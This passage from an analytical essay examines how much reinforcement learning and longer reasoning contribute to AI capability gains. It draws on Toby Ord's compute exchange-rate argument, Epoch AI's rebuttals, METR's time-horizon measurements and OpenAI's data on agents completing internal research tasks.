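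About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning. Reasoning models barely stood out at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken, but were far ahead in mathematics. Ho and Berg suspect this is partly because mathematical answers can be checked and partly because developers have focused on mathematics.

### Ord's exchange rate

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same Claude data differently in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He draws a line through the trained model's scores at different token counts and finds the older model only slightly below it. On a version of AIME, the line rises from 20% to 80% as the tokens increase 100-fold, or 30 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, answers 30 times as long would add about 44 points, and the two- to threefold lengthening with thinking off would add 9 to 14.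 Ord concludes that most of the gain came from longer reasoning. The estimates also differ because Ho and Berg measure gains as equivalent pretraining compute, while Ord measures them in percentage points.

Ord then estimates how much scores improve with further increases in RL compute. In OpenAI's two o1 charts, 100 times as much inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore needs roughly twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so on this reading a 10,000-fold rise in RL compute matches a 100-fold rise in inference compute.

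A later OpenAI chart covers a longer range, with scores for o1 and o3 together rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also compares finished models and finds that o3 needs about a third of o1's tokens to reach the same score, and GPT-5 about a third of o3's. A threefold saving in tokens for each tenfold increase in RL compute fits his exchange rate.

The o1 to o3 comparison is the stronger of these two checks, because OpenAI (2025) says it increased training compute by an order of magnitude between them. GPT-5 is not an independent check, because Ord infers its increase from the pattern he is testing. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* supports Ord's view that the longer chart shows RL compute alone. The chart's earliest point has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores about 25% on AIME, which would be unlikely if the axis included pretraining.

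### Cheap from a tiny base

Ord argues that developers gained so much from reinforcement learning, despite this poor exchange rate, because they began with so little of it that multiplying it by ten hardly changed their total compute. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 is similar. The table measures all compute in units of one pretraining run.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
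|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row of the table is a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and each gives about the same improvement as tripling the tokens in every answer. At the top of the table, that increase raises total training compute by 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by almost ten.

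Ord extends the argument to the jumps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining. Earlier estimates equated each jump with about 1,000 times more inference compute, which at his exchange rate means a million times more RL compute. He estimates that developers had already increased RL compute by that much by November 2025 while at most doubling their total training compute. He considers a second such increase infeasible because it would multiply the total by about a million.

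Ord chose the 1% starting point as an illustration, and the real one is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as its base model's pretraining. Starting from 20%, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise total compute from 1.2 to 3 times the pretraining amount, a 2.5-fold increase. DeepSeek's own figure for R1-Zero, $202,000, is about 3% of the roughly $6 million it cost to pretrain the base model. The period when developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total compute may therefore have covered fewer tenfold increases than the table suggests.

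Reinforcement learning can still be worth its cost after parity if enough people use the model. Suppose pretraining and reinforcement learning each cost $100 million. Ten times as much reinforcement learning adds $900 million, while tripling the tokens in every answer adds twice the current cost of serving users. Training is therefore cheaper if serving the model currently costs more than $450 million. For the next tenfold step, the threshold is $4.5 billion. Ord notes that leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them, so the point at which more reinforcement learning stops being worth its cost depends on the size of the market as well as on parity.

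### One verdict per attempt

Ord connects the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, every token of text shows the model the right answer to one prediction. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single verdict. If its chance of success is *p*, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

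bits of information. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds 10% of the time and 0.08 at 1%.

If each token of ordinary text gives a model 3 bits of information it could not have predicted, pretraining on 10,000 tokens provides 30,000 bits, while one graded attempt of that length provides at most 1. For an attempt of 110,000 tokens, about the length of Xiaomi's, the ratio is at least 330,000 to 1. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the site of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

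These figures are upper bounds on how much a model can learn, but they don't measure how useful the information is. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts delivered at most 5.3 million bits, about 660 kilobytes, yet its AIME score rose about fivefold. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its existing strategies more often, a small amount of well-aimed information could be enough. Graders that rank the successful attempts, as Xiaomi's did, supply more than one bit per attempt.

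A commenter on a forum copy of Ord's essay, *How well does RL scale?* (2025), raised a mathematical objection. If reinforcement learning always needs *k* times as much compute as a more efficient method, a log-linear score becomes

$$a+b\log_{10}\frac{C}{k} = (a-b\log_{10}k)+b\log_{10}C$$

Low information per unit of compute moves the curve to the right but doesn't change its slope, *b*, so it can't by itself explain why Ord's slope for reinforcement learning is shallow. To explain that, the information per unit of compute would have to keep falling as training proceeds.

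Ord accepted the point and suggested that the slope of score against compute does fall, because the attempts grow longer. In DeepSeek's run, attempts lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so total compute grew with the square of the steps. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope against compute is halved. Ord called this a rough calculation with fairly large assumptions.

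The commenter agreed with the calculation but expected a milder penalty, estimating that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, rather than a million times as much. The explanation also suggests that a developer could avoid some of the penalty by keeping attempts short.

### How firm the 10,000-fold figure is

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replies to Ord. It accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because it rests on slopes read from a few points. It also objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. Ord's paper partly answers this with a later copy of the chart, whose labels confirm the 100-fold range.

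Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on how a developer trains. It cites the ScaleRL recipe, whose slope was more than twice that of plain GRPO on comparable tests, though with far less compute than o1 used. Cheng and colleagues' runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model allow another check. The last column below shows how much more RL compute it would take to raise a score from 20% to 80% at each slope.

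| Evidence on AIME | Points per tenfold increase in RL compute | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 chart | 16.5 | 4,300-fold |
| OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3 | 15.5 | 7,400-fold |
| Qwen, mathematics problems | 13 | 41,000-fold |
| Qwen, mathematics and programming problems | 22 | 530-fold |

The Qwen run with programming soon began to flatten, so the last figure is not a reliable forecast. But adding programming problems to the training set changed the estimate by a factor of nearly 80. The estimate from OpenAI's charts also depends on the scale used. Measured in log-odds, the o1 chart implies about 11,000-fold and the longer chart about 4,500-fold. Ord's 10,000 is a fair reading of what OpenAI published, but it describes one company's training in 2024 and early 2025 and shouldn't be treated as a constant.

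Epoch AI expects the slope to have improved since then. When reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget, OpenAI had little reason to use that compute efficiently, and developers have since built better and more varied tasks. The reply doesn't measure the slope of any newer frontier model, so the improvement remains a conjecture.

### Falling costs and shorter reasoning

Epoch AI also disputes that longer answers will stay expensive. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as chips improve, smaller models catch up with larger ones, and models reason more concisely. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports the same range for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It uses price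 data from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

Epoch AI's most concrete example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low reasoning effort. The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much. At that rate, the total cost would fall about fivefold in a year, which is the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

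The example shows that a score first reached through long reasoning can later be reached with less. It doesn't show which change shortened the reasoning, because the two models may differ in size, pretraining and reinforcement learning. Meta's thought compression is more direct evidence, because a length penalty shortened one model's answers during training and its score later resumed rising. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic greatly shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

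These savings apply to work that models could already do. Xiaomi's models used more tokens as their scores rose on long software tasks, which fits Epoch AI's concession that harder tasks often need more steps. Epoch AI also warns in its reply that small models trained to imitate larger ones can be brittle and may look better on benchmarks than in use. The evidence therefore supports Ord on the cost of a new capability when it first appears, and Epoch AI on its cost a year or two later.

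Ord had already allowed for falling costs in his 2025 comments under the essay. He argued that a consumer who pays about $1 a day might accept $10, but not the $1,000 that a thousandfold increase in inference would require. After one tenfold rise in price, tokens per query could grow only as fast as efficiency improves, which he put at about threefold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase at a constant price would take six years. At Epoch AI's rate of 5 to 10 times a year, it would take three or four, but Epoch AI measures the cost of matching an older model, which can fall faster than the cost of running the newest one for longer. Ord was less sure about businesses, which might pay much more per query.

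Ord has also changed his prediction of when the slowdown will come. The first version of his essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, allowed for one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5. The November paper allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, February 2026), an online question-and-answer session, he expected about a tenfold increase before parity and another tenfold after it. He predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and thought that compute scaling would contribute roughly half as much to AI progress as before. He added that a benchmark that ignores cost may not reveal the problem. Strong scores in 2026 therefore don't refute his claim, and testing it would also require tracking the cost of each gain.

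### Gains that the charts run together

Ho and Berg think o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. If so, better pretraining explains part of o3's lead over o1, and estimates that credit the whole lead to reinforcement learning overstate its effect. Correcting them would strengthen Ord's case that the returns to reinforcement learning are poor.

Longer answers may contribute to the gains in both of OpenAI's charts. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, its curve against RL compute also includes the benefit of longer thinking. In that case the two slopes partly measure the same effect, and dividing one by the other doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of longer thinking. OpenAI doesn't say how long o1's answers were at each point on the training chart.

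Tool use also complicates these estimates. OpenAI trained o3 to decide when to use tools, and it scored 98.4% on AIME 2025 with a Python interpreter. Tools can replace much of a model's written reasoning, as they did for GPT-6 Luna in Zhou and colleagues' tests. A model that uses tools this way appears to reason better per token on a chart of score against tokens, and the method would count the tool's contribution as a gain from training. External memory that keeps a model from repeating its analysis would have the same effect on the chart.

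A developer can avoid some of these problems by saving versions of one model during reinforcement learning and testing each at several answer lengths. *T1* (2025) does this for an open model, plotting AIME 2024 accuracy after fine-tuning and at 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the reinforcement learning steps, with answer limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. All the versions share the same pretraining, and the fine-tuned one provides a score at long answer lengths, which the Claude comparison lacks. Outsiders can't repeat this with closed models because companies don't release the intermediate versions.

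## Trend lines and records of real work

The comparison in *T1* worked because the team had saved several versions of one model. For closed models, outsiders usually have only a release date and some scores, so they plot a trend and look for when progress sped up. Some developers have also begun to publish how often their agents finish real tasks their staff assign.

### The bend in Epoch AI's index

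The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI combines at least four benchmark scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, nearly 90% faster.

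To find such a break, a researcher can fit a line that bends once:

$$y(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-t_0)$$

*y* is the score at time *t*, *b* is the slope before the break date *t*₀, and *b* + *c* is the slope after it. The researcher tries every possible break date and keeps the one with the smallest squared errors. A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the improvement must be large enough to justify the two extra parameters, *c* and *t*₀. One common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, prefers the line with the lower value of

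$$n\ln(E/n) + k\ln n$$

where *n* is the number of models, *E* the sum of squared errors and *k* the number of parameters. With 20 models, the bend has to remove at least 26% of the squared error to win.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four capability measures, scored their predictions for the following six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process. A separate trend for reasoning models predicted best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure. The data are therefore better evidence of a speed-up than of a sharp break on a particular date.

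### Why the date suggests reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering. The trend line steepens in April 2024, five months before o1, but this is only weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause of the faster gains. In Epoch AI's table, o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the best earlier model, and a trend line made of two connected straight segments can fit a sudden jump only by steepening before it. The scores are also imprecise. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and Epoch AI urges caution about estimates from before 2023, which help to set the earlier slope.

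The timing of the gains can't prove what caused them, because developers increased reinforcement learning, reasoning length and inference compute together. The trend line for non-reasoning models can't serve as a control either. Epoch AI's series of record-setting non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it can't show how such models would have progressed if developers had kept investing in them.

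DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, and R1 scores 139.7 on the index to V3's 133.1. That 6.6-point gap is more than a year's progress at the rate for non-reasoning models. But R1 also writes much longer answers, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from training and how much from thinking, as with the Claude comparison in the previous section.

The index may also overstate how general the speed-up was. The three measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration even though a program scores the answers. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI thinks developers have not targeted this setup with reinforcement learning. The lack of tools might also explain the result,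 or there may be too little data, since WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

### The pace in 2026

On Epoch AI's figures, the pace of improvement has stayed about the same. The best score rose by 12.4 points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and by 7.4 points in the next six months, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These are annual rates of about 13 and 15 points, but the difference amounts to only about one point over six months, and Fable 5's interval is six points wide. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025. That index uses a different mix of benchmarks, so the higher figure is weak evidence of a further speed-up.

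Progress at Anthropic may have accelerated more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. According to its findings, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate includes unreleased models. An earlier estimate without the newest models was about 1.7.

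METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. This would be a different kind of cause from reinforcement learning, tool use and external memory, because faster research can improve all three at once.

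The evidence for that guess is mostly secret because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautioned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

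### METR's time horizon

METR is better known for its time horizon, which measures task difficulty by how long people need. A model's 50% horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model would complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this doesn't mean the model can work alone for that long, and that agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people.

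METR runs each model on a suite of tasks and fits a curve relating success to task length. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where *p* is the chance of success and β determines how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Naam puts its 80% horizon at four hours (an earlier article of his gives three). With four hours, β is 1, so each doubling of task length halves the odds of success.

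*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is 17-fold growth a year. Its previous suite of tasks had given a doubling time of 109 days, or 10-fold growth a year. METR attributes the change mainly to the new mix of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

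The suite also has too few hard tasks. In January METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but Opus 4.6 soon solved some of the hardest. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 11 months. For some tasks, METR lacks reliable human times and uses experts' estimates instead.

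A more basic limit of METR's curve is the kind of task it measures. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: software scores every task automatically, agents never deal with other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. The curve therefore describes the same kind of checkable work as Epoch AI's measures.

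METR tried to address this by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

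### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own, with tasks grouped by how long a person would have needed. The data come from work that OpenAI's researchers wanted done.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 |
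| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 |

Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching runs and 25% in writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for users). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and evaluation.

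The rise from March to October may not come entirely from better models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures overstate progress if researchers learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, and understate it if they became more ambitious. Agents may also have spent more computation on each task, since the median researcher's daily usage in October would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's public prices, 62% more than in September.

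The November rates also count only work that agents finished without human help. In OpenAI's earlier data, from January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Counting assisted successes would give much higher rates for the same agents.

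### Naam's comparison and the replies

Naam argues that this record of real work falls far short of what benchmarks predict. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. To estimate current models' 80% horizons on METR's suite, he uses a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, it doubles about every 130 days. The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-work figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, overshoots by more than 100 times.

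Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in either projection. If that is right, the gap is widening, and a few more doublings won't close it.

One reply is that METR's human times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field may work up to ten times faster. A task that METR labels as ten hours might take an OpenAI researcher one. Naam accepts this and notes that METR and the *AI 2027* team both expected such a gap, but a tenfold difference doesn't fully explain a 33-fold one. In an earlier article, he also concedes that the comparison isn't like for like.

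Measuring at the 80% level also makes the gap look especially large. If some assignments fail for reasons unrelated to the model's skill, such as a vague request or a missing password, the 80% horizon falls sharply, far more than the 50% horizon does. The table shows this effect for a model with Mythos Preview's horizons.

| Share of assignments that fail regardless of length | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
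|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| 10% | 2 hours | 12.8 hours |
| 15% | 1 hour | 11.2 hours |
| 18% | 24 minutes | 10.2 hours |
| 20% | none | 9.6 hours |

Some real assignments seem to fail at every length. In OpenAI's data up to July, agents completed only 86% of tasks under 15 minutes without help. If 15% of assignments fail regardless of length and OpenAI's staff are ten times as fast as METR's testers, a model with Naam's extrapolated horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. It would complete about 47% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 33% of four-to-eight-hour ones, close to the reported 46% and 35%.

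This calculation shows only that two ordinary differences between tests and work could produce a gap of this size. Tenfold is the top of METR's range, and the 15% is a guess based on the short tasks. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and tool errors, so the remaining failures would need other causes.

The growth rate looks different on longer tasks. A curve through OpenAI's two March figures reaches 35% at tasks of about 1.6 hours. By October, agents had reached 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 5.7 hours. The task length at 35% therefore grew 3.6-fold in seven months, doubling in just under four months, which is about the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. This estimate uses only two points from each month, and the mix of tasks may have changed, but it suggests that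 agents improved on long tasks about as fast as the benchmarks imply, while their reliability on short ones lagged.

### Whether checkability explains the gap

If reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on tasks that a program can check, agents should do worst on tasks that can't be checked this way. METR's November results fit this, as do the views of OpenAI's researchers, who told the company that agents are still worse than people at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

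OpenAI's success rates fit less well. Agents succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions but only 25% of the time on code for serving models, even though code is easier to grade automatically. These categories probably also differ in length and difficulty. Some infrastructure code may also need a large cluster to test, which would make it expensive to repeat as a training task. Dwarkesh Patel described the same obstacle for computer use.

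METR has also tested agents on an open-ended task with an exact score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to beat an already highly optimised version. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain. An exact score was therefore not enough for the models to make large gains, although people also struggle to find improvements after 78 earlier records.

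It is hard to test with benchmarks whether AI models have improved more on tasks with checkable answers, because tests with clear answers are the easiest to build. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes striking gains during 2025 where answers are easy to verify. Its benchmark examples are three question sets with definite answers, so they allow no comparison with hard-to-check work.

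Missing context is a rival explanation. A benchmark task usually comes with everything needed to solve it, while a colleague's request may depend on last week's meeting. Lee also points out that goals can change during a project and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. A model can therefore have the skill and still fail. Better notes and access to internal documents would fix failures from missing context but would do little for a model that can't judge whether an experiment is worth running.

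Differences in scoring could also explain part of the gap. METR's suite accepts any answer that passes an automatic check, while an OpenAI researcher may step in because working code is badly organised or hard to maintain. The same output could then count as a success in METR's suite and a failure at OpenAI.

None of these series isolates the effect of any one cause. Each new point on Epoch AI's or METR's chart represents a different model, often with more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, credits much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification and harnesses, but METR's graph can't confirm this because it doesn't show how developers achieved the improvement. OpenAI's record has the same problem because its models, the way they were used and possibly the tasks changed between March and October. To find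 out what the newer models contributed, OpenAI would have to run its March model on a fixed set of October's assignments, with October's harness and the same computing budget.
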